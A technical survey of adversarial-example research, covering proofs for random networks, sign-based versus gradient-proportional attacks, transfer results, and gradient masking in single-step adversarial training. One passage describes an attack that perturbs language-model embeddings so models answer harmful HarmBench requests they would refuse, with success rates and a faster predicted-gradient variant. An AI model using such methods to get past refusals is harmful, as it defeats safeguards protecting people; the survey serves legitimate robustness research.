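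Each wᵢ·x is a standard normal variable, because x has length √d and the weights have variance 1/d. The network applies the activation ψ to each of these k values, gives each result a random sign, adds them, and divides by √k. For large k, the output f(x) is therefore approximately normal, with mean zero and variance E[ψ(Z)²], where Z is standard normal. For ReLU the variance is ½, so f(x) has a typical size of about 0.71.

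The gradient is

∇f(x) = (a₁ψ′(w₁·x)w₁ + … + a_kψ′(w_k·x)w_k) / √k.

The gradient's mean squared length is E[ψ′(Z)²]. For ReLU this is also ½, because about half of the units are active and each active unit contributes a vector of length 1 before the division by √k, so its length is about 0.71 too.

If f were linear, a gradient step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ would bring the output to zero, and a longer step would reverse its sign. For a wide ReLU network, this ratio behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, which is below 2 about 95% of the time. A step of length 2 would then reverse the sign of about 95% of outputs. At d = 3,072, that step is 3.6% of the input's length.

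Since f is not linear, Bubeck and colleagues have to show that its gradient barely changes over such a short distance. With a smooth activation, the second derivative of f in any fixed direction is a sum of k terms with random signs, and its size is typically 1/d. The bound must hold in every direction, and covering the sphere takes a number of directions that grows exponentially with d. This raises the bound to about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms. Over a step of constant length, the gradient therefore changes by about 1/√d, while its length stays of order 1.

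ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so for wide ReLU networks Bubeck and colleagues bound the number of hidden units that switch on or off. A perturbation of length R switches a given unit with probability at most R√(2 log(d)/d) + 1/d. For R = 1 and d = 3,072, this bound is 7.3%. The other units contribute the same amount to the gradient before and after the step.

### Direction, length and curvature

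The proof also works for steps that point well away from the gradient. Its bound on the gradient's change holds for every perturbation up to a given length, in any direction, so any direction at a fixed acute angle to the best one also works if the step is long enough. For ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues point out that the attacker could step along a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k, which is the same for every input. In a wide network this direction is about 45 degrees from the gradient, so the step must be about 1.4 times as long.

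The same reasoning covers the sign step, although Bubeck and colleagues do not state this. Apart from a small part along x, the components of ∇f(x) behave like independent normal draws, so the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is about 0.80. A sign step therefore has to be 1.25 times as long as the normed-gradient step to have the same first-order effect. For a random network, using the gradient instead of its sign makes the step about a fifth shorter in Euclidean length but does not affect whether an attack exists.

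The step needed to change the sign of f(x) has a length of about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so this length divided by the input's length is the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient. In a random network these two vectors are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√d, so a short step is enough to outweigh the input's small component along the gradient. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, note that reversing the output of even a random linear classifier takes a perturbation of order ‖x‖₂/√d with high probability, so the theorem's scaling is essentially the best possible.

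Curvature could make the argument fail. In an early version of their paper, Bubeck and colleagues bound its effect with an inequality. Let ρ be the largest change in the gradient within one step's length of x, as a fraction of the gradient's length at x. The true change in f differs from the linear prediction by at most a fraction ρ of that prediction. Suppose f(x) = 0.7 and the attacker picks a step predicted to lower the output by 1.4. If ρ = 0.1, the output falls by at least 1.26 and changes sign. If ρ = 0.6, the guaranteed fall is only 0.56, and the output may stay positive. A longer step may not help, because ρ can grow with the step's length. Some trained models curve sharply enough to make a single step fail.

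### How much the guarantee says at ordinary sizes

The theorem describes what happens as d becomes very large, and its constants are poor for real images. For smooth activations whose slope never exceeds 1, the proof bounds the step's length by 64√log(1/γ)/c³, where c² = E[ψ′(Z)²] is at most 1. For a 95% guarantee, this bound is at least 110, which is twice the length of an input with 3,072 features. For ReLU, even if every constant were 1 and γ were 37%, the conditions would require both more than 268,000 hidden units and fewer than 84.

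The experiments are better evidence than the proof for networks of ordinary size. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random ReLU networks for each architecture, tried 100 random inputs on each, and searched for the smallest multiple of the gradient, up to 20, that reversed the output. With one hidden layer and with d and k both above 50, the search succeeded on every input. It also succeeded on every input for networks with up to six hidden layers, though the deeper ones needed larger d and k.

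A multiple of 20 allows a step about 14 units long, twice the length of an input with 50 features, so the success rate at small d does not show that small perturbations work. The step sizes are more informative, because both the smallest multiple that worked and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as d and k grew. The relative size of the perturbation therefore fell as 1/√d.

### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

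*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the theorem to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. A single gradient step again reverses the sign of the output, and the step's length relative to the input's is at most a constant times √(log(1/δ)/d), where δ is the failure probability. The constant grows exponentially with depth. The theorem also requires the narrowest layer's width to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. In the proof, that power is 240 times the number of hidden layers, so no network that could be built meets the requirement.

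The proof shows that the gradient is stable throughout a ball around x by checking a fine grid of points and extending the result to the points in between. A narrow layer limits the dimension of the ball's image in all later layers, so a much smaller grid covers it.

Bartlett and colleagues also show that the result can't hold for networks of unlimited depth. With at least d³ hidden layers of a suitable equal width, a random ReLU network gives nearly the same output for all inputs of equal length, with probability at least 0.9. The sign of the output never changes across these inputs, so the network has no adversarial examples among them, but it is useless as a classifier. For d = 3,072, this result requires about 29 billion layers.

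The upper limit on width was a limitation of the proofs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed it, so extremely wide random networks are no safer than moderately wide ones. The paper allows any non-constant continuous activation whose slope exists and is continuous almost everywhere, and grows no faster than a polynomial.

Montanari and Wu study f only along the line through x in the direction of the gradient. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same weights as f. They split the weights into the part that determines the numbers wᵢ·x and the part perpendicular to x. The second part is independent of those numbers, so they can treat it as a fresh random draw. Their proof requires less linearity than the earlier proofs, but it gives no guarantee for the sign step, because that step moves off the line.

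Results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that adversarial examples exist for these networks with no restriction on width. The proof uses the geometric fact that, in a high-dimensional space, a set containing a fixed share of the space lies close to almost every point. This shows that an adversarial example is nearby but not how to find it. The guaranteed distance also shrinks with the number of channels at each position rather than with the total number of features, so the bound is not useful for a colour photograph, which has only three channels.

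In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel returned to the single step. They prove that, for smooth activations and constant depth, a gradient step of constant length reverses the output of a random convolutional network with probability at least 0.95. When most features are not close to zero, the step's length relative to the input is of order one over the square root of the total number of features. The proof requires that the number of channels not grow too much from layer to layer and that it be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. Image networks usually start with three channels and add many more, so these conditions also fit them poorly.

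### What carries over to trained networks

The theorem shows that random weights and a high-dimensional input are enough to make a network vulnerable, so adversarial examples need not come from overfitting or from misleading patterns in a dataset. Trained networks may be vulnerable for a different reason, because training makes the weights depend on the data, and the gradient may then no longer be almost perpendicular to a typical input.

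The closest result for trained networks assumes that training hardly moves the weights. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) covers two-layer ReLU networks in which every hidden unit's weight vector ends within a constant times 1/√k of its starting point. One gradient step of relative length about 1/√d still reverses the network's answer, whatever algorithm produced the final weights. The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. If those constants were 1, no width would qualify for inputs with fewer than about 3 million features.

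Wang and colleagues tested the prediction on networks that tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using images of 25 to 784 pixels. The networks misclassified fewer than 1% of clean test images, and the shortest gradient step that fooled them shrank roughly as 1/√d. But with 784 pixels and perturbations a fifth of the input's length, adversarial training made the networks completely robust to PGD once their weight vectors could move slightly more than 25/√k. For k = 1,000 that distance is 0.79, or about 3% of a weight vector's initial length in this set-up. Adversarial training can therefore remove the vulnerability inherited from random weights while changing those weights only slightly, at least on a very easy task.

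Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, let the weights move freely but restrict the data. They assume that all inputs lie in a subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions than the full space, and they train only the first layer. Each gradient update to a weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in that subspace. The components of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keep their random initial values, however long training lasts.

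The input gradient therefore stays large in those directions. If a fraction p of the hidden units is active, the perpendicular part of the gradient has length at least √(pℓ/2d) with high probability. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 components capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10's 3,072 features. If the images lay exactly in those 216 dimensions and half the units were active, the bound would be 0.48, not far below the 0.71 of a random network. The real images lie there only approximately, so training also changes the weights somewhat in the other directions.

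A large gradient does not by itself guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues prove in a second theorem that a short perturbation reverses the output. This perturbation combines the perpendicular parts of all the weight vectors rather than following the gradient. They include the weight vectors of inactive units because they could not otherwise guarantee that those units stay off. The direction is the same for every input, up to its sign. The theorem also requires ℓ ≥ 32(k − 1)log(k²d), which allows at most eight hidden units in the CIFAR-10 example.

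If leftover random weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that using smaller initial weights or L2 regularisation, which shrinks all weights a little at each update, reduces the gradient perpendicular to the data subspace. In experiments on three-layer networks, smaller initial weights in the first layer also increased how far PGD had to move an input to change the network's answer. They made almost no difference to attacks confined to the data subspace, so they do not address this second source of adversarial examples.

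Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* measures the relative change in the gradient, the ρ in the inequality above, on one CIFAR-100 model and one ImageNet model. The change was very small along random directions and larger along adversarial ones. The average along adversarial directions was nearly the same for both models, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many features. In the random-network theorem, the relative change falls as d grows, so the similar averages only partly support near-linearity after training. Both models also came from a benchmark of robust networks and may be more linear than ordinary ones.

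Longer training can make a network more or less robust, depending on the data. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites proofs of both outcomes and shows that even when training improves robustness, it can do so too slowly to matter. Its example is a ReLU network with two hidden units trained on two points, −1 and 1, for which the most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance left after a million steps would take about a trillion steps.

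## Keeping the gradient's proportions in image attacks

The angle between the sign step and the gradient is larger in networks trained on photographs than in random networks, where the cosine is about 0.80. When Cheng and colleagues attacked four ImageNet classifiers with repeated sign steps, the cosine averaged 0.59 to 0.63, an angle of 51 to 54 degrees. Gradients with Laplace-distributed components would give 0.71, so these gradients are concentrated on relatively few pixels. At equal Euclidean length, a step along the gradient would increase the loss 1.6 to 1.7 times as much as a sign step, to first order.

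Cheng and colleagues concluded that taking the gradient's sign makes attacks inefficient. Their Fast Gradient Non-sign Method (FGNM) keeps the gradient's proportions while staying within an L∞ limit, and they report that it raises transfer success by up to 27.5 percentage points. No step within an L∞ limit has a larger first-order gain than the sign step, so first-order gain can't explain the improvement.

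### The algorithm

Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) divides the budget ε into T sign steps of size α = ε/T. FGNM replaces the sign vector with a rescaled gradient. At each step the attacker:

1. computes the gradient g at the current image;
2. multiplies it by ζ = ‖sign(g)‖₂/‖g‖₂, which makes it as long as the sign vector;
3. adds αζg to the image;
4. clips any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original.

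If no component is zero, a pixel whose gradient equals the root-mean-square value moves by α, as it would in a sign step. A pixel with five times that gradient moves by 5α, and one with a tenth of it moves by α/10.

An adjustable version drops the requirement of equal length and sets ζ to 1/|g|₍K₎, where |g|₍K₎ is the K-th smallest absolute value among the gradient's components. The pixel with that value moves by α, and every pixel with a larger gradient moves further. A small K gives a long step that needs heavy clipping, while a large K gives a short step that stays close to the gradient's direction. In a single step with α = ε and K = 1, every pixel with a nonzero gradient would reach or pass the limit, so clipping would produce the ordinary sign step.

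### Transfer between ImageNet models

Cheng and colleagues used 1,000 images from a 2017 attack competition and a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They computed perturbations on four source models (Inception v3, Inception v4, ResNet-152 and Inception-ResNet v2) and tested each perturbation on the other three and on DenseNet-161. They also applied FGNM to several attacks that improve transfer by changing how they compute the gradient. The table gives success rates (%) averaged over the 16 source-target pairs.

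| Attack, ten steps | Sign | FGNM, equal length | FGNM, adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (I-FGSM) | 27.7 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| With momentum, a running sum of past gradients | 56.6 | 55.4 | 60.0 |
| With random resizing and padding of the image | 49.8 | 58.7 | 64.2 |
| With gradients averaged over shifted images | 26.9 | 33.5 | 47.0 |
| With gradients averaged over five scaled copies | 52.0 | 63.5 | 72.6 |

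Cheng and colleagues ran no single-step test, despite the method's name. Their untargeted attacks, which count any wrong answer as a success, take ten steps, and their targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class, take twenty. The main gains, including the average of 9.5 points for untargeted transfer, therefore come only from multi-step attacks.

The adjustable version produced the 27.5-point maximum, raising success against Inception-ResNet from 30.6% to 58.1% with scaled copies and ResNet-152 as the source. This is weak evidence about direction, because the adjustable version also makes longer perturbations, about 75% longer than those made with signs in the plain attack. Cheng and colleagues also chose K = 120,000, out of about 268,000 pixel values, by comparing success rates on target models, which an attacker without access to those models could not do.

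The equal-length version is a cleaner test. Its perturbations in the plain attack ended up about 10% shorter than the sign attack's, yet it gained almost 10 points. (The paper gives the reduction as 2.1%, but 2.1 is the difference in units of length.)

The equal-length version also did better against three adversarially trained models. Average success rose from 10.5% to 19.0% for the plain attack and from 21.5% to 40.3% for the attack with scaled copies. The adjustable version added only about one more percentage point in each case. For these targets, Cheng and colleagues set K to 200,000, which shortens the step. If the components followed a Laplace distribution, this K would make the two versions' steps almost equally long, which would explain their similar results.

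Targeted attacks rarely transferred with either kind of step. When three models supplied the gradients and a fourth was held out as the target, the plain sign attack succeeded on at most 1.2% of images, the equal-length version on at most 4.6%, and the adjustable version on at most 10.5%. The abstract reports an average gain of 12.7 points and a maximum of 15.1 for targeted attacks against defended models, but those figures measure success on the models that supplied the gradients. On held-out defended models, the average gain was 7.4 points for the equal-length version and 8.3 for the adjustable one.

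### Curvature, transfer or clipping

If the gradient's components followed a normal distribution, a single FGNM step as long as a sign step that uses the whole budget would exceed the limit at 32% of the pixels. After clipping, it would lie 18 degrees from the gradient, compared with 37 degrees for the sign step, but its first-order gain would be 14% lower than the sign step's. With Laplace-distributed components, it would be 17% lower.

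The ten-step attack largely avoids this loss because most of the budget is still available at each step. A sign step moves every pixel by α, a tenth of the budget, while an FGNM step can move a pixel by up to 10α if it has not moved before. With Inception v3 as the source, the equal-length version exceeded the limit at only 0.8% of pixel values on the tenth step. With so little clipping, the two attacks effectively take steps of equal Euclidean length, and the gradient is the best direction for a step of fixed length.

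Curvature helps explain why the pixels stay so far from their limits. Cheng and colleagues report perturbation lengths of 20 to 21 for the plain sign attack and 46 to 47 for the sign attack with momentum. Both take ten sign steps of the same size, so these must be the lengths of the accumulated perturbations, and much of the plain attack's movement must have cancelled out. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for Inception networks, ten steps in the same direction would reach a length of 65, and ten mutually perpendicular steps would reach 20.6, which matches the plain attack. Its successive sign vectors were apparently almost perpendicular, so the gradient must have changed greatly with each step, even though a step uses only a tenth of the budget.

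Clipping reduces the method's advantage. With momentum, successive steps reinforce each other, and by the tenth step the equal-length version exceeded the limit at 15% of pixel values. Its average success was then 1.2 points below the sign attack's. Some of the benefit remained against the adversarially trained models, where the momentum attack improved from 21.8% to 25.2%.

It is harder to tell whether keeping the gradient's proportions helps transfer specifically. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 99 to 100% of images on their own source models with any kind of step, which left little room for improvement. Targeted attacks with random resizing did improve on the three source models, from about 92% success with signs to 96% with equal-length gradients. Keeping the proportions therefore helps on the source models too, and better transfer may follow from that. A separate transfer benefit is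 possible if different models tend to have large gradients at the same pixels but differ in their gradients elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues did not compare source and target gradients, so their results cannot test this idea.

The evidence best supports an explanation based on curvature and repeated steps that leave most of the budget unused. It gives no reason to expect that keeping the gradient's proportions helps in a single step that uses the whole budget. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 experiment by Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa in which FGSM worked much better with the gradient's sign than with the raw gradient.

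### Raw gradients and a hidden variable

Yang and colleagues asked why simply removing the sign function from PGD weakens it. PGD starts each step from the clipped perturbation, and with raw gradients the clipping discards information about how large the earlier gradients were at each pixel.

Suppose the limit is 8 pixel levels and two successive raw steps would move a pixel by +20 and then −5. After the first step, clipping reduces the change to 8. The second step then brings it down to 3, even though the gradients favour a positive change by 20 to 5. The *raw gradient descent* (RGD) algorithm of Yang and colleagues stores the unclipped total in a hidden variable. The total goes from 20 to 15, so the pixel stays at its limit of 8. RGD computes each gradient at the clipped image but adds it to the hidden variable:

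hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + α∇L(x + clip(hₜ)).

If h starts at zero, it always equals α times the sum of all gradients so far. RGD therefore resembles a momentum attack that does not decay past gradients or apply the sign function.

Yang and colleagues compared the three methods in seven-step attacks with a budget of 8/255 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Signed PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 43.19%, clipped raw gradients to 44.54% and RGD to 42.88%. Signed PGD pushed 86.9% of pixel values to their limits, compared with 59.1% for clipped raw gradients and 70.6% for RGD. RGD was slightly stronger than signed PGD even though it pushed fewer pixel values to the limit.

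The improvement was consistent but small. RGD left accuracy lower than signed PGD did in 17 of 19 combinations of model and budget and matched it in the other two, and its largest advantage was 1.15 points. The gap narrowed when both attacks took more steps. Putting two RGD steps at the start of a 100-step attack from the AutoAttack suite changed accuracy by at most 0.33 points.

After the first of the seven steps, accuracy was 65.51% with PGD and 55.65% with RGD. The gap may not be due to RGD's use of the raw gradient, because PGD started from random noise and RGD from the clean image. PGD's first step also moved the average pixel by 0.0167, only about half of the 0.031 that a full FGSM step would use.

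RGD improved transfer attacks more. In ten-step attacks on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the source model and a budget of 16/255, the success rate against DenseNet-121 was 77.6% with gradient signs, 42.8% with clipped raw gradients and 81.1% with RGD. Against Inception v3, the rates were 44.0%, 35.0% and 54.6%.

The poor results for clipped raw gradients appear to conflict with those for FGNM, which also clips after every step yet transfers better than the sign attack. A likely reason for the difference is that FGNM gives every step the same length before clipping, whereas Yang and colleagues multiplied every raw gradient by one fixed number. With a fixed multiplier, an image with small gradients barely changes, while one with large gradients reaches the clipping limits immediately. Clipping is therefore probably only part of the reason earlier raw-gradient attacks failed.

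Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss gained in each step, and this bound grows with the size of the change to the perturbation. They cite it to explain why signed PGD works, since sign steps make large changes. But the bound implies only that a small change cannot gain much, so a large change in a poor direction may still gain nothing.

### Step sizes that never shrink

*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains the weakness of repeated sign steps in terms of step size. Since sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ/|gᵢ|, a sign step is a gradient step in which pixel i has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|. As a pixel approaches its best value, its gradient shrinks towards zero and this step size grows without limit, so the pixel still moves by α and overshoots. If the best change for a pixel is 2.4 levels and α is 1.6, sign steps take it to 1.6, then 3.2, and then back and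 forth between the two indefinitely. A step that keeps the gradient's proportions moves the pixel less as its gradient shrinks.

This can make longer attacks worse. With ResNet-50 as the source, Inception v3 as the target and a budget of 16/255, I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% at two iterations to 15.5% at twenty. Cheng and colleagues compared FGNM with ten-step sign attacks. A sign attack with one or two steps might have transferred better, so some of FGNM's gain may come from avoiding a decline that a shorter sign attack would also avoid.

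Tao and colleagues propose multiplying each component of the momentum by its own factor, which never increases from one step to the next. For a concave loss, they prove that the loss at the average of the images produced over T steps is within a constant times 1/√T of the highest loss in the budget. The theorem does not directly cover the attack, because network losses are not generally concave and the algorithm returns the last image instead of the average. In experiments, the method transferred better and more stably than existing sign-based attacks.

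The algorithm as printed may be closer to FGNM than its description suggests. Each factor starts at 1 and becomes the smaller of its previous value and 1/|mᵢ|, where mᵢ is the pixel's momentum. Tao and colleagues divide each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the momentum. With more than 100,000 pixel values, |mᵢ| is then normally far below 1, and 1/|mᵢ| is far above 1. Unless the software starts the factors at a larger value, they would all stay at 1 and the update would keep the momentum's proportions. The improvement would then come from dropping the sign and shrinking the overall step size.

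### How exact the direction must be

An attacker may have only a rough estimate of the gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) tests such estimates on language models. These models convert each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attack perturbs the embeddings so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

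Computing an exact gradient requires a backward pass through the network, which takes most of the attack's time. Ciosek and colleagues instead fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient's direction from activations in a middle layer. The attacker runs the model only as far as that layer, applies the formula and takes the signs of the result. In one set of tests, fitting the formula took 159 to 260 seconds, and the faster attack saves that much time after 1,280 to 2,113 prompts.

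The predictions were not very accurate. On the model Qwen2.5-3B, their cosine similarity to the exact gradient ranged from 0.33 to 0.43, and 59 to 65% of their signs were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. If exact and predicted components follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the expected share of correct signs is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, or 63% for ρ = 0.4. Because the sign errors fall mostly on small components, the predicted sign step keeps a fraction ρ of the exact sign step's first-order gain, or 40% for ρ = 0.4.

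Success rates on the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, in per cent, were as follows:

| Model | One sign step, exact | One sign step, predicted | Ten-step PGD, exact | Ten-step PGD, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 6.8 | 35.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 11.6 | 72.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6 | 15.4 | 49.3 | 15.4 |

With predicted gradients, the single-step attack kept between about half and four-fifths of its success, while the ten-step attack kept less than a third. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that errors build up from step to step. Predicted sign steps also saved time, producing 4.11 successful attacks per second on Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.65 for exact ones.

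A more accurate gradient did not always make a stronger attack. In a test of normed-gradient steps on Qwen2.5-3B with a fixed L2 budget, the exact gradient succeeded on 6.1% of HarmBench prompts. Predicted gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.39 to the exact gradient succeeded on 12.6%, and those from a different predictor, with a similarity of 0.33, succeeded on 20.7%. The attack uses the gradient of the score for one target output, but a judge model determines success from the whole response, so the step that raises the score most may not produce the most harmful answers.

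With exact gradients, single sign steps beat single normed-gradient steps on all three models (12.6% vs. 9.7%, 24.5% vs. 6.1% and 18.6% vs. 10.0%). Ciosek and colleagues tuned the L∞ and L2 budgets separately, so the steps may differ in length as well as direction.

### Signs that agree between neighbouring pixels

In images, an attacker can estimate many components of the gradient together because neighbouring ones tend to be similar. Sahu and colleagues found substantial correlations between nearby pixels' gradients in 100 MNIST digits and 50 ImageNet photographs. They used this pattern in a single-step attack that requires only the target's loss values. The attacker models the gradient as a random normal vector in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, measures the loss at several slightly altered images, and computes the most likely gradient from those measurements. The attacker then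 takes a single step along the sign of this estimate. With few queries, this attack outperformed more complex methods.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, found that the similarity remains when only the signs are kept. Their attacker sees only the target's predicted label. The attack starts from a blocky pattern of +1s and −1s whose frequencies match the clean image's, then flips groups of equal signs to see which changes bring the image closer to a wrong label. Grouping reduces the roughly 150,000 signs of an ImageNet picture to between 6,000 and 20,000 units.

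The starting patterns were effective on their own. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the median L∞ change needed to make ResNet-50 mislabel an image was 0.341 for Gaussian noise, 0.069 for the frequency-matched pattern, and 0.072 for a pattern of alternating blocks that was the same for every image. With the change limited to 0.05, the fixed-block-size version of the complete attack succeeded on 20.5% of 200 ImageNet images within 5 queries and on 51.5% within 50. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison succeeded on 22.5% within 50 queries.

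Liu and colleagues also cite earlier findings that an attacker who recovers the signs of the largest 20 to 30% of gradient components can succeed on more than 70% of images. The first-order gain makes this plausible. If the components followed a Laplace distribution, the largest 20 to 30% would supply 52 to 66% of the sign step's gain, and random signs for the rest would add nothing on average.

The very largest components share a sign with their neighbours much less often. Among the top 2% by magnitude, Liu and colleagues found that runs of equal signs were about one pixel long in convolutional networks and about two in vision transformers. A blockwise pattern therefore gets many of these signs wrong. If the components followed a Laplace distribution, the top 2% would supply about 10% of a sign step's first-order gain but about 25% of a normed-gradient step's. An attacker who can estimate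 the gradient only in blocks therefore loses less by taking a sign step than by trying to keep the gradient's proportions.

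## Models trained on single-step attacks

Adversarial training updates a network's weights after every batch of perturbed inputs, and these updates can lower the training loss without making the network robust. They only have to reshape the loss near each input so that the gradient there no longer leads to damaging perturbations. This has happened repeatedly in networks trained on sign steps.

### Label leaking on ImageNet

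In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 on batches of 32 images, 16 of which they replaced with perturbed versions. They drew a new perturbation budget for each perturbed image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained at one fixed budget resisted attacks only at that budget.

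A network trained on FGSM classified perturbed photographs more accurately than clean ones, which should never happen if the attack works. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% after a sign step with a budget of 2, and 88.7% with a budget of 8.

Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss for the true label, so the perturbation depends on that label. They believe that the sign step is simple and predictable enough for a network to recognise, which lets it read the label off the perturbation. The effect disappeared when they built the perturbations without the true label. Their preferred alternative, Step-LL, steps towards the class that the network considers least likely:

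δ = −ε·sign(∇L(x, y_LL)).

Label leaking, in which a network scores higher on adversarial images than on clean ones, disappeared when the network was trained and tested with Step-LL. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 8. The effect also disappeared under iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even in perturbations built without the true label, and explains it geometrically. For perturbation budgets between about 1 and 3, the gradients at the clean and perturbed images became slightly negatively correlated. Moving along the clean image's gradient can then lower the loss, which raises accuracy even if the perturbation doesn't encode the label. This explanation requires only that the loss curve sharply near the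 data, as later measurements found it does.

Kurakin and colleagues also retested the MNIST network from 2014. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, they found label leaking on 79 of 10,000 test digits, too few to stand out among the errors that the attack caused.

Multi-step attacks still fooled the ImageNet networks. At a budget of 8, an iterated version of Step-LL left the adversarially trained network with 3.0% accuracy and an ordinary one with 1.8%. Kurakin and colleagues still expected the defence to be useful against attackers without access to the network, because multi-step perturbations transferred poorly. At a budget of 16, 56% of the FGSM images that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a second copy, compared with 13% of the iterated Step-LL images.

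### Gradient masking and a random first step

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that the same networks were vulnerable to single-step attacks too. Training on a single-step attack minimises the loss at the point where the step lands. A flexible network can make this loss small by being robust to every perturbation within the budget. It can also do so with

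L(x + δ_step, y) ≪ max L(x + δ, y), where the maximum covers every δ within the budget.

In that case, the single step has become a poor attack, but perturbations that fool the model still exist. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

They tested for it on the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with Step-LL. A Step-LL perturbation reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the trained network. The cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss around each image was steep, but the gradient pointed in a poor direction for a single-step attack.

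Transfer attacks confirmed the masking. At a budget of 16, the trained network's error was 26.6% under Step-LL perturbations computed on the network itself and 35.2 to 36.3% under those computed on four other networks. The adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 had shown a small gap of the same kind.

To get away from the misleading region around the image, Tramèr and colleagues take a small random step before computing the gradient:

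x′ = x + α·sign(z), where z is random normal noise,

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(x′, y)).

The attack still needs only one gradient. With α set to ε/2, each pixel moves by ε/2 in a random direction and by ε/2 in the direction given by the gradient. The two movements cancel at about half of the pixels. On average, the perturbation has half the first-order gain of a full sign step, yet it fooled every network more often. The version in the table uses Step-LL's gradient, and the figures are error rates in per cent.

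| Network | Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two Step-LL steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random first step made the attack more effective than a first step along the network's own gradient did. The random step also made attacks on ordinary networks more effective, so their loss is probably rougher near the data as well.

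Training on the randomised attack did not produce a robust network. A small MNIST network trained this way for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) classified more than 90% of images correctly under the randomised attack, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues had more success training a network on perturbations that its training could not weaken, because they were computed on other, fixed networks. This ensemble adversarial training reduced the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception-ResNet v2. Both networks remained about as vulnerable as before to the randomised and multi-step attacks computed directly on them.

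### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training got a second chance in 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found a version that worked. It starts at a random point within the budget, takes a sign step from there, and clips the result:

δ = clip(η + ε·sign(∇L(x + η, y))), with each ηᵢ uniform between −ε and ε.

On ImageNet, 15 epochs of single-step adversarial training gave about 30% accuracy under PGD. "Free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient both to perturb the input and to update the weights, reached 31% in 92 epochs.

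Wong and colleagues also found that when other versions of FGSM training failed, the network had overfit to the FGSM examples and lost its resistance to PGD within a couple of epochs. They named this catastrophic overfitting, and proposed testing the network with PGD on a training batch and stopping training when accuracy collapses.

The collapse is easy to miss because accuracy on clean images hardly changes and accuracy under FGSM jumps, sometimes above clean accuracy, as in label leaking. Only a stronger attack exposes it. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 without early stopping ended at 0.00% adversarial accuracy, compared with 50.48% for training on ten-step PGD. The same collapse occurs in a classifier of particle jets.

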